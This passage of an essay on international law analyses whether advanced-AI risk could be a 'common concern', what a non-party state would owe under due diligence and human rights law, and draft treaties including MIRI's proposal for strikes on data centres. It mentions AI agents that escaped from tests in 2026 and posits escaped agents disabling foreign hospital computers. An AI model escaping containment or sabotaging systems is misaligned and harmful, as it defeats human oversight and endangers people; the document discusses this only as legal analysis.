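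On several of these points, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than the climate. Few states have the technology, its use could harm everyone, and the dangerous objects belong to somebody. According to the preamble of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the risks of these weapons "concern the security of all humanity". All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the treaty. In 2018 the five permanent members of the Security Council declared that it neither bound them nor contributed to customary law. The main AI powers could respond similarly to a declaration about AI that they had not supported.

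### No equivalent of the atmosphere

Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the same atmosphere, whereas AI systems run in data centres that stand on some state's territory and belong to a company or a government. This difference matters because the International Court of Justice based every state's right to complain about climate harm on a shared interest in commons such as the atmosphere, and an AI laboratory in California or Hangzhou is not a commons.

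A common concern does not have to involve shared property. Most of the world's species live within national borders, under national sovereignty, and states still agreed that conserving them is a common concern. With AI, states would share exposure to the same danger. This explains why a foreign government might take an interest in a laboratory, but the argument about shared property that the Court used for the climate does not automatically apply to AI.

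*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, lists seven candidates for a shared good that AI could damage, including safe and controllable systems, shared scientific knowledge, and human autonomy, but does not choose between them. The length of the list is a problem because governments would have to agree on what they were protecting before they could say who had harmed it.

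### Heritage for the benefits, concern for the risks

People who want the gains from AI spread more widely are asking for much of what common heritage provides on the seabed, such as shared income and a say in management. They can argue that AI models learn from text, images and computer code produced by people all over the world, so the profits should not all go to a few firms. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), for example, argue in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that states should agree on sharing before the largest profits arrive, because promises are easier to make while nobody knows who will have to pay. They cite a proposed "windfall clause", under which a company would commit in advance to donate its profits above a very high threshold. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level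 of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Common heritage suits these claims as an aspiration, but it fits AI poorly under existing law. Nobody owned the deep seabed when states declared it common heritage, whereas chips, data centres and model weights all have owners. Crop genes are a closer precedent, and there national sovereignty prevailed over free access for everyone. A state that hosts a leading AI company would be very unlikely to accept a status that denied the company ownership of its models. According to Xinhua, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted each country to be able to develop and use AI as it sees fit, which sounds more like sovereignty than common ownership.

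Common concern fits the risks better because it does not change who owns the technology. A government could accept that the danger from its laboratories matters to other countries without giving up a share of the laboratories or their revenue. The same feature made the label acceptable for climate change in 1988. It also means countries hoping for a share of AI's benefits would get nothing from the label alone, and might want something in return for supporting it.

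### What governments have said so far

Official texts on AI often express alarm, but most were never meant to bind states. A state accepts a legal duty only if it commits itself to some conduct and intends that commitment to be binding.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The declaration is the clearest acceptance of the danger by the states that matter most. Its closest wording to "common concern" is "AI safety risks of shared concern", a phrase it uses to set a research agenda. The signatories resolved to cooperate and placed a particularly strong responsibility for safety on the developers, but they took on no binding obligations themselves.

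General Assembly resolution 78/265 of March 2024 has wider support. The United States proposed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It deals mostly with using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development and leaves out military uses. Its firmest paragraph calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. States already have to respect human rights, so this paragraph applies an existing duty to a new technology. The resolution does not address the loss of control over advanced systems.

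The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is different because it is a treaty. Its parties must adopt measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider most of these obligations redundant, because well-established international rules already contain them. They also point to the convention's exceptions for national defence, national security and systems still in development, and to its weak coverage of private companies. The last two gaps are serious for advanced AI, since private companies were testing the agents that broke out in 2026. A state that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, can join only if the existing parties agree unanimously.

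Three further statements came in November 2026. The first was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Promising to act goes further than expressing concern, but "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide what it has promised.

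Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks.

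A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended to commit itself and had been specific about what it would do. The phrase "some guardrails" doesn't specify what a state would do. The agreement to keep a human involved in military decisions is more specific, but only one side's minister has described it, and it concerns the use of AI in war more than the safety of advanced systems in general.

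At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable. Guterres is an international official, so his appeal is not state practice. Governments' replies will be better evidence of what they accept.

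Governments have not jointly called AI risk a common concern of humankind, as they did with climate change and biodiversity, though individual delegations may have used the phrase in speeches. The recurring idea in 2026 is human control, which appears in China's and Bessent's accounts of the Shenzhen meeting and in the Barbados participants' call for an initiative on frontier models. States could find it easier to agree on that aim than on a label, though they have yet to define human control.

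### How the label could become official

The quickest way to recognise the risks of advanced AI as a common concern would be a General Assembly resolution. Any member state could propose one, as Malta did for the climate, and the Assembly could adopt it within months. A separate paragraph of the resolution could start negotiations on a treaty. The resolution would not bind anyone, and American support is far from certain. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Recognising a common concern would not create such control, but American diplomats might see it as a first step towards it.

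The other way is through the preamble of a framework convention, a treaty in which states agree on aims, general commitments and a regular conference, and leave the detailed rules to later agreements called protocols. The 1992 climate convention is one example. Villalobos and Maas think the model could bring together states that might otherwise form two rival groups, one around the United States that emphasizes safety and another around China that emphasizes sharing benefits. Each group could accept general wording on the other's priority before arguing over details.

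Adopting a framework convention first and protocols later can be slow. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. At the Kyoto pace, an AI convention that entered into force in 2028 would have its first protocol in force in 2039. The ozone treaties were far quicker, with the protocol concluded less than three years after the convention. To avoid a long delay, Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention. It would contain firm rules wherever states already agree, perhaps including bans on certain systems, and would list protocols that the parties must negotiate, possibly by fixed dates. It could also make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

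In a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe a possible first protocol on safety that would sort AI systems into four tiers.

1. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules.
2. Systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met global standards.
3. Systems with higher but tolerable risk could be developed and run only in a joint international laboratory.
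4. Systems with unacceptable risk would be forbidden until safeguards improved.

For comparison, the CIGI paper mentions that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an AI model, so the tiers depend on a science of risk that is still in its early stages.

The protocol's draft duties are clear enough and would bind its parties. For example, no state could allow an AI system under its effective control to pose an unacceptable risk to global public safety, unless the international community had authorised it. The convention's principles would recognise that AI's challenges need international cooperation, which is close to what "common concern" means. Governments could add the phrase to these principles or leave it out without changing any obligations.

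### Why "global public good" means something else

Scientists have been readier than governments to adopt a label, but they chose to call AI safety a "global public good" rather than a common concern. In September 2024, a group of leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Venice and called on the world to recognise it as one. Gardels reproduces their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They wanted an international body to coordinate national safety authorities, proof from developers that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, and independent research funding eventually equal to a third of spending on AI research and development.

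In economics, a "public good" is something that nobody can be excluded from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a low risk of pandemics. Because everyone is tempted to let others pay for such goods, calling AI safety a global public good is an argument about funding and incentives. "Common concern" is a legal label for the danger itself, and its best-supported effect is to stop a government from dismissing foreign criticism as interference in its domestic affairs.

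Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways of supplying a public good, which help show when outsiders matter. Some goods depend on everyone's combined effort, as with cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Others depend on a single breakthrough, such as a reliable method for proving that an AI system is safe, which one laboratory could discover and share. The third kind depends on the weakest link, as in disease control, where an outbreak in one badly monitored country endangers all the others. AI safety has elements of each. The weakest-link element gives the best reason to worry about a capable state that stays outside an agreement, because the members could not make up for its carelessness.

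Blomquist and colleagues also give reasons to be wary of the term. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that create most of the risk may find it easier to avoid blame. Developing countries may suspect that safety rules will slow their own use of AI, much as they feared that emissions limits would hold back their industries. The climate convention addressed that fear by giving richer countries heavier duties, and an AI agreement would probably need something similar.

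Sharing safety research can also spread dangerous abilities. A method for understanding a model's inner workings may help other developers build a more powerful one. A state could therefore accept that AI safety benefits everyone and still have a legitimate reason to keep some of its research secret. This is much less of a problem for common concern, because recognising a shared danger does not require anyone to publish research. States would still have to decide how much information they owe one another about what goes wrong.

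## What would a state outside an AI agreement owe?

Suppose 150 states join a treaty on advanced AI. Each promises that nobody on its territory will train an AI system with more than 10²⁵ computing operations unless an international agency approves, and each must let the agency's inspectors into its data centres. The preamble calls the risks of advanced AI a common concern of humankind. State N does not join. A private company in N, one of the world's leading AI developers, is preparing a training run ten times the cap. N is a member of the United Nations and a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but it has not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

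The members might claim that N owes any of five duties.

| Possible duty | Does it bind N now? | What the label would add | Practice that would be needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the cap and admit inspectors | No | Nothing | For the cap, capable non-parties keeping to a stable limit because they think the law requires it; for inspections, it is hard to imagine any that would be enough |
| Prevent serious harm abroad | Probably, for harm N knows about and for serious physical harm; less certain for the rest | A reply to the claim that the developer is N's own affair | Legal claims after AI incidents, and governments that answer them in legal terms |
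| Assess risks and warn others | Yes for a known, imminent danger; not yet for each large training run | Some support for sharing information | Governments assessing large runs and notifying others as a matter of law |
| Cooperate in good faith | Only in the general terms of the UN Charter | More than for any other duty, because it marks AI risk as a task for all states | Non-parties taking part in talks, and protests that a refusal to talk is unlawful |
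| Justify its own policy | Not as a legal burden of proof | A reason for N to answer questions | Settled duties, and years of treaty practice to compare N with |

### The cap and the inspections

A cap on the computing power used to train AI is unlikely to become customary law because proposed limits vary so widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Computing power is convenient to limit because governments can measure it and systems trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so two of the researchers in the review would revise the limit every couple of months.

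A specific number can become custom, as the twelve-mile limit of the territorial sea did, but that limit has not changed since. If the AI agency kept lowering its cap, a customary duty to follow the cap would bind N to the future decisions of a body in which it has no vote. The International Seabed Authority's control of mining is unlikely to become custom for the same reason.

A fixed prohibition would have a better chance of binding N. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, a group of leading scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. If capable states outside the treaty followed such a rule and said the law required them to, the rule could eventually bind N. Inspections would still need N's consent, because foreign officials who enter its data centres without permission violate its sovereignty, and a preamble that N never accepted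 cannot give that permission.

### Harm that has nothing to do with pollution

The duty to prevent serious harm abroad is part of customary international law, so it binds even a state that refuses to sign an AI agreement. But the leading cases on it, from the Trail Smelter arbitration to the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, are about pollution. The best authority for extending it to AI is the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned naval mines.

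In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (1949) held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and warned nobody, though the court did not establish who had laid them. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from a coast where Albania kept lookouts, and laying the mines would have taken more than two hours. In a test on a moonless night, observers on shore could see and hear a small, blacked-out ship. On the day of the explosions, the lookouts reported the British ships almost two hours before the first one struck a mine.

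The judges based Albania's duty on three principles: elementary considerations of humanity, freedom of navigation, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The third could easily apply to N. Suppose the developer's AI agents escape from a test and begin disabling hospital computers in State X, and X tells N's government. N did not launch the attack, but it now knows about it and can order the developer to act. If N does nothing, its position is much like Albania's.

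The training run is a harder case because nobody is yet violating X's rights while the developer is only training a risky system, so N has no violation to stop. X would have to rely on a duty to reduce risks before harm occurs, like the duty the Court applied to climate change.

Some governments already accept that duty outside environmental law. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page of official statements collected by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, includes Costa Rica's view that states have two duties. The first concerns known acts against another state's rights, as in the Corfu case. The second requires states to prevent significant harm to people, property or the environment abroad, even from lawful activities. Costa Rica applies the second duty to physical harm of any kind and to non-physical harm done through computers. Norway applies it to hazardous activities of any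 kind, though it sees no general obligation to prevent cyber operations.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities are narrower. They protect people, property and the environment, but only from an activity's physical consequences. They would not cover a fall in foreign share prices. They might cover a fire at a chemical plant that an AI agent had sabotaged, although the chain of causes from the training run to the fire is longer than the drafters had in mind.

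Kenny (2023) objects to the whole extension. He argues that due diligence only describes how hard a state must try to comply with some other rule, and is not an obligation in its own right. In the Corfu case, he identifies that other rule as the right of ships to pass through the channel. He also cites the Court's 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, in which the judges said that the content of a duty to prevent varies between treaties and declined to set a general rule. A standard of care for river pollution therefore does not automatically apply to software.

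Kenny is right that "due diligence" must be tied to a specific rule. But his reading of the Corfu judgment is too narrow, because the judges listed freedom of navigation and the duty concerning territory as separate principles. X would still have to identify a right of its own that N had allowed someone to violate. For an attack on X's hospitals, the obvious one is territorial sovereignty.

### What governments have said about cyber operations

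Governments have argued for years over whether the Corfu principle applies to hacking, and their statements are the closest thing to state practice on AI. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this as a voluntary norm. Kenny considers this clear evidence that no binding duty exists. Canada, which is still studying the question, says that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a legal one.

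According to the statements on the CCDCOE page, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and more than a dozen other states now regard the duty as law. The 55-member African Union took the same view in 2024. Israel denies that the duty binds states in cyberspace, New Zealand is not yet convinced, and Britain finds too little state practice to support it. *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* records that Argentina has also rejected it.

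The positions of the two leading AI powers matter most here. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and acceptance as law that a general obligation would need. China said that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for computer activities that undermine national security or interests, but did not say whether this was a legal rule. If N were either country, it could argue that it was a specially affected state and had never accepted the duty.

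The American position is closer to the others than it first appears. In the same statement, the United States says that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. It may mean this only as policy, but if it ignored X's warning about the escaped agents, its inaction would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

Even states that accept the duty disagree about what N has to know. Austria, Norway and Switzerland think it is enough that a state should have known. New Zealand says that if a duty exists, it should require actual knowledge, which would give N a reason not to ask what its developer is doing. Ireland would impose a stricter duty than most, requiring reasonable preventive measures once a state is aware of an identifiable risk that people under its jurisdiction intend to carry out harmful operations.

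Israel makes the best practical argument against the duty. It says that a government can supervise a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralised. This is persuasive for a hacker with a laptop but much less so for N's developer. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about three months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so N's government would almost certainly notice. In this respect the developer resembles the power plant, at least until it publishes the finished model for anyone to download.

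No government appears to have accused another state of breaking this duty through an AI accident. The European Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic concern the companies' obligations under EU law, not any duty of the United States. Formal protests between governments, and replies that dispute the facts but not the rule, would be much better evidence that the duty covers AI.

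### Warnings, assessments and talks

N's firmest procedural duty is to warn other states of a serious danger it knows about. Albania lost its case largely because it failed to give such a warning. Austria holds that diligence in cyberspace requires at least informing the injured state. Italy also accepts the general duty, but says that a state should share relevant information without having a general international obligation to do so. The two states may have different situations in mind, since the case for warning is stronger for an attack already under way than for a routine test result.

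The Chernobyl accident of 1986 suggests that states prefer not to rely on custom for notification of accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Sweden detected the radiation two days later. No state brought a legal claim over the delay, but within five months governments had concluded a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI incident might lead to a similar treaty, though N would have to join it to be bound by its details.

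No established rule requires N to assess a large training run before it begins. The customary duty to carry out impact assessments comes from environmental law, and Kenny's objection applies to extending it to AI. N might still need to make some assessment as part of taking reasonable care, because a government cannot easily show that it was careful about a danger it never examined. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal ordered Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant because "prudence and caution" required it. Both had joined the law of the sea convention, so the order is more a model for N and its neighbours than an authority against N.

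The duty to cooperate is similar. In its 2025 opinion the Court relied partly on environmental treaties and practice, which don't cover AI. That leaves N's general pledge in the UN Charter to cooperate in solving international economic, social and health problems. If the General Assembly, with N's support, called AI risk a common concern, N would find it harder to refuse to discuss the risk at all. But, as with climate change, it would be hard to tell whether N was negotiating honestly or stalling.

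### Does the right to life already require N to regulate?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that N is already obliged to regulate its developer, whether or not there is an AI treaty. They are concerned with the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and their argument does not need the label "common concern".

1. Scientists cannot agree on how likely this outcome is, but many experts think the probability is above zero.
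2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. The principle belongs to general international law and is not limited to the environment.
3. The right to life obliges a state to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
4. Every state must therefore regulate AI now, without waiting for proof.

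For the second step, they point to precaution in treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and to European Union judgments that apply it to public health. They also cite a 2011 opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which treated precaution as part of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". For the third step, they rely on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant that N has joined. In a 2019 general comment, the committee said that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can be in violation of the right to life even if nobody dies.

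The third step is the strongest. Human rights courts have long required governments to supervise dangerous businesses, so N cannot reply that the developer is a private company. The European Court of Human Rights has said that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. In a Turkish case that Druzin and colleagues cite, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in 1993 and killed 39 people who lived beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities of this danger. N would be in a comparable position if its own safety institute reported a specific flaw in the developer's security and the government ignored the report.

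#### Is precaution a general rule?

The article's own footnotes contain much of the evidence against the second step. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that the precautionary principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong version of the principle for the environment, thinks that general international law confines it to that field. Even the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards recognising it as customary law.

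Druzin and colleagues acknowledge a weaker interpretation, on which precaution permits a state to regulate before the evidence is complete but doesn't require it to. This reading would protect N from some trade complaints if N chose to restrict its developer, but it would not require N to do so.

In 2025, the International Court of Justice treated precaution only as part of the care that an existing duty requires, so the duty must have another source. Druzin and colleagues try to derive it from the right to life, so their argument depends on how far that right extends.

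The size of the risk is a further difficulty. A probability above zero is a lower standard than either "plausible indications" or a "reasonably foreseeable" threat, and almost any new technology would meet it. The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 made some accidents foreseeable, but saying that extinction is foreseeable is a much larger claim. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders about rising seas to show that a threat may qualify even if it is ten or fifteen years away. But the committee in that case found that Australia had violated other rights, not the right to life, partly because the country still had time to act.

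#### People in other countries

Under the covenant, N owes its duties to people within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. X's citizens are normally outside both. Druzin and colleagues rely on a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant harm abroad if it controls the activity causing that harm. They conclude that this clearly covers AI development.

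The European court has since taken a different view. In April 2024 it rejected a complaint that six young people in Portugal brought against 32 other European states over their greenhouse gas emissions. The judges held that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because activities on its territory affect them. The two courts interpret different treaties, and N's covenant is a third, so the question remains open and "clearly" is too strong.

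The extinction scenario avoids much of this problem, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill N's own residents, whom N clearly has a duty to protect. The gap is more serious for smaller disasters that begin in N and harm only foreigners. These disasters are also easier to foresee.

Druzin and colleagues add that the right to life is customary law and so binds states outside the human rights treaties. The ban on arbitrary killing is customary law, but it is less certain that custom includes a detailed duty to regulate uncertain technological risks, because the evidence for that duty comes mostly from bodies that interpret particular treaties. This would matter if N were China, which has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

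#### What would N have to do?

Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. The courts they cite require a legal framework and continuing assessment of the risk, but give each government some freedom to choose its methods. N could pass a law that lets the developer test its own systems and report to a small office in a ministry, and then claim to have complied. X might think the law weak, but it would struggle to show that the right to life required a cap of 10²⁵ operations or visits from foreign inspectors.

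The argument therefore supports only minimal duties. N must probably give its developer at least some supervision, and it must not ignore a specific, credible warning. These duties have some value, particularly for N's own citizens, but they are far less than the treaty requires of its members.

### Would N have to prove that it is being careful?

Under the Court's 2025 opinion, if a state has not joined the climate treaties and does not cooperate as their members do, it must show that its policies meet its duties under customary law. The AI treaty's members might try to put the same burden on N.

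The same burden would be hard to apply to AI, because it followed from facts about climate law that have no parallel there. The Court had already found customary duties that applied to every state. Almost every state had joined the climate convention, and three decades of reports, conferences and national plans showed what membership involved, so a court could compare an outsider's conduct with that of members. An AI treaty would have no comparable record in its first years, and N could fairly ask what standard its cooperation was supposed to match.

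Climate science was also much more settled than research on catastrophic AI risk. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court treats the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as the best available science. It also notes that the date at which customary duties arose may depend on when scientists understood the causes and effects well enough. N could argue that researchers do not yet understand catastrophic AI risk that well. The Court also repeats that a court may not anticipate the law before lawmakers have made it.

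Druzin and colleagues argue that developers should have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, because the developer holds most of the relevant information. They take this argument from a dissenting judge in a 1995 case on French nuclear tests. The requirement is sensible as a condition for a national licence, and N could adopt it now. But Druzin and colleagues accept that it lacks sufficient support as a rule of international law.

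The members could use a more modest method from the Corfu case. The Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its territory and Britain could not investigate there. One clue was a telegram in which Albania protested about British ships but did not complain about the minefield in its own waters. Similarly, if N's government had quietly disconnected its ministries from the developer's systems, a court could infer that it knew of a danger. The members would still have to prove their case, but N could not defeat it simply by keeping its records secret.

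### Who could complain, and where?

If AI agents from N damage hospitals in X, X can complain as the injured state. The remedies are the same as for climate harm, including compensation for the damage caused by N's failure to act. X does not have to prove that N controlled the agents, because N is responsible for its own failure. Japan makes this point about hackers, whose links to a government are often impossible to prove.

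States that suffered no damage have a weaker position on AI than on the climate, because a private data centre is not a commons like the atmosphere. They could argue that a danger to all of humanity concerns every state at least as much as the atmosphere does. The "common concern" label could have its greatest legal effect here, since a resolution applying it to AI risk would be evidence that every state has such an interest. But those states would still need to show that N had broken a customary duty.

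Anyone who fears a catastrophe will want to complain before it happens, but in Costa Rica's account, a state breaches the Corfu duty only if the harm occurs. In 2007 the Court took a similar view of the duty to prevent genocide. Human rights law is more useful here, because the UN committee accepts that a state can violate the right to life by failing to address a threat. A separate duty to assess the risk or consult other states would also help, since a state can breach it before anyone is harmed.

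X could not bring the dispute before the International Court of Justice without N's consent. The Corfu case went ahead because Britain and Albania signed an agreement to submit it, after the Security Council recommended that they go to the Court. Albania still refused to pay the £843,947 that the judges awarded, and the two governments did not settle until the 1990s.

Druzin and colleagues see an advantage in human rights bodies, many of which can already hear complaints. N's residents could use them if N had accepted the relevant procedure. But neither the United States nor China, the two states that matter most, lets individuals bring complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee. The General Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for a non-binding opinion on AI, and it would not need N's agreement to do so.

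### How draft treaties treat outsiders

Because N owes so little under existing law, people who draft AI treaties rely on pressure to bring outsiders in. One plan that Scholefield and colleagues review, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, would have an international body certify countries that meet its safety standards. Members would refuse imports whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. Like the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas recommend, this plan would leave N free to stay out but put it at a disadvantage if it did.

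The harshest terms are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by which it means AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI offers the text as an illustration and says its staff are not experts in international law. The draft would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the example, and require members to put any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips under international monitoring.

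Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. They would also need the new agency's authorisation to sell those states other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include many used in cars and phones. The draft also encourages members to use satellites and other surveillance to look for dangerous projects in non-party countries.

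If these measures failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a state developing superintelligence or about to try, whether or not that state had joined. These could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. They would also promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and would remain a possible target afterwards.

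The draft allows action against outsiders on the ground that their conduct is "in violation of" its own articles, but a state that never joined cannot violate them. The members' promise not to call a strike an act of aggression would bind only them, and N would keep every right it has under the UN Charter.

### Trade pressure, countermeasures and force

Refusing to trade with N is usually lawful, even if it is unfriendly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American economic measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, did not break the customary rule against intervention, but that the embargo did break a trade treaty between the two countries. If N belongs to the World Trade Organization, it would have similar treaty protection, and members that stop selling it chips would need to rely on an exception, most likely the ones for security or for protecting human life.

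The best precedent for this approach is the 1987 protocol on the ozone layer, which bars its parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with states outside it. Every UN member eventually joined. Nuclear weapons are a more discouraging comparison. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired nuclear weapons, and other governments responded to India's first test in 1974 mainly by tightening export controls. Chips may be easier to withhold than uranium, because few companies can make the best ones. But if those companies are in N, N could put pressure on the parties instead.

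Countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement with N, are lawful only if N has already broken a duty. N breaks no duty by staying outside the treaty or exceeding a cap it never accepted. Ignoring the attack on X's hospitals could justify countermeasures, since Denmark and Switzerland say that an injured state may take them in response to a failure of diligence in cyberspace. They would have to be proportionate. X could clearly take them as the injured state, but the right of uninjured states to do so is disputed, and Cottier would turn that right into a duty.

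A state that cannot point to a breach might plead necessity instead. International law excuses some otherwise unlawful acts if they are the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the danger. A member of the agreement might plead necessity for breaking a chip contract with the outside state's government, but it would have to show more than a possible catastrophe at an unknown date.

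Necessity cannot excuse aggression. Under the UN Charter, states may use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or when the Security Council authorises it. MIRI argues that self-defence may have to come earlier because a superintelligence could act so quickly. Governments disagree about how close an attack must be before a state may respond with force, but training a model is not an attack, and N may not intend to harm anyone. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent a future nuclear threat, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. France has said that a state's failure to stop cyberattacks from its territory does not justify force against it. A member that bombed N's data centres with only the treaty as justification would be breaking the law, even if N had ignored every request to slow down.
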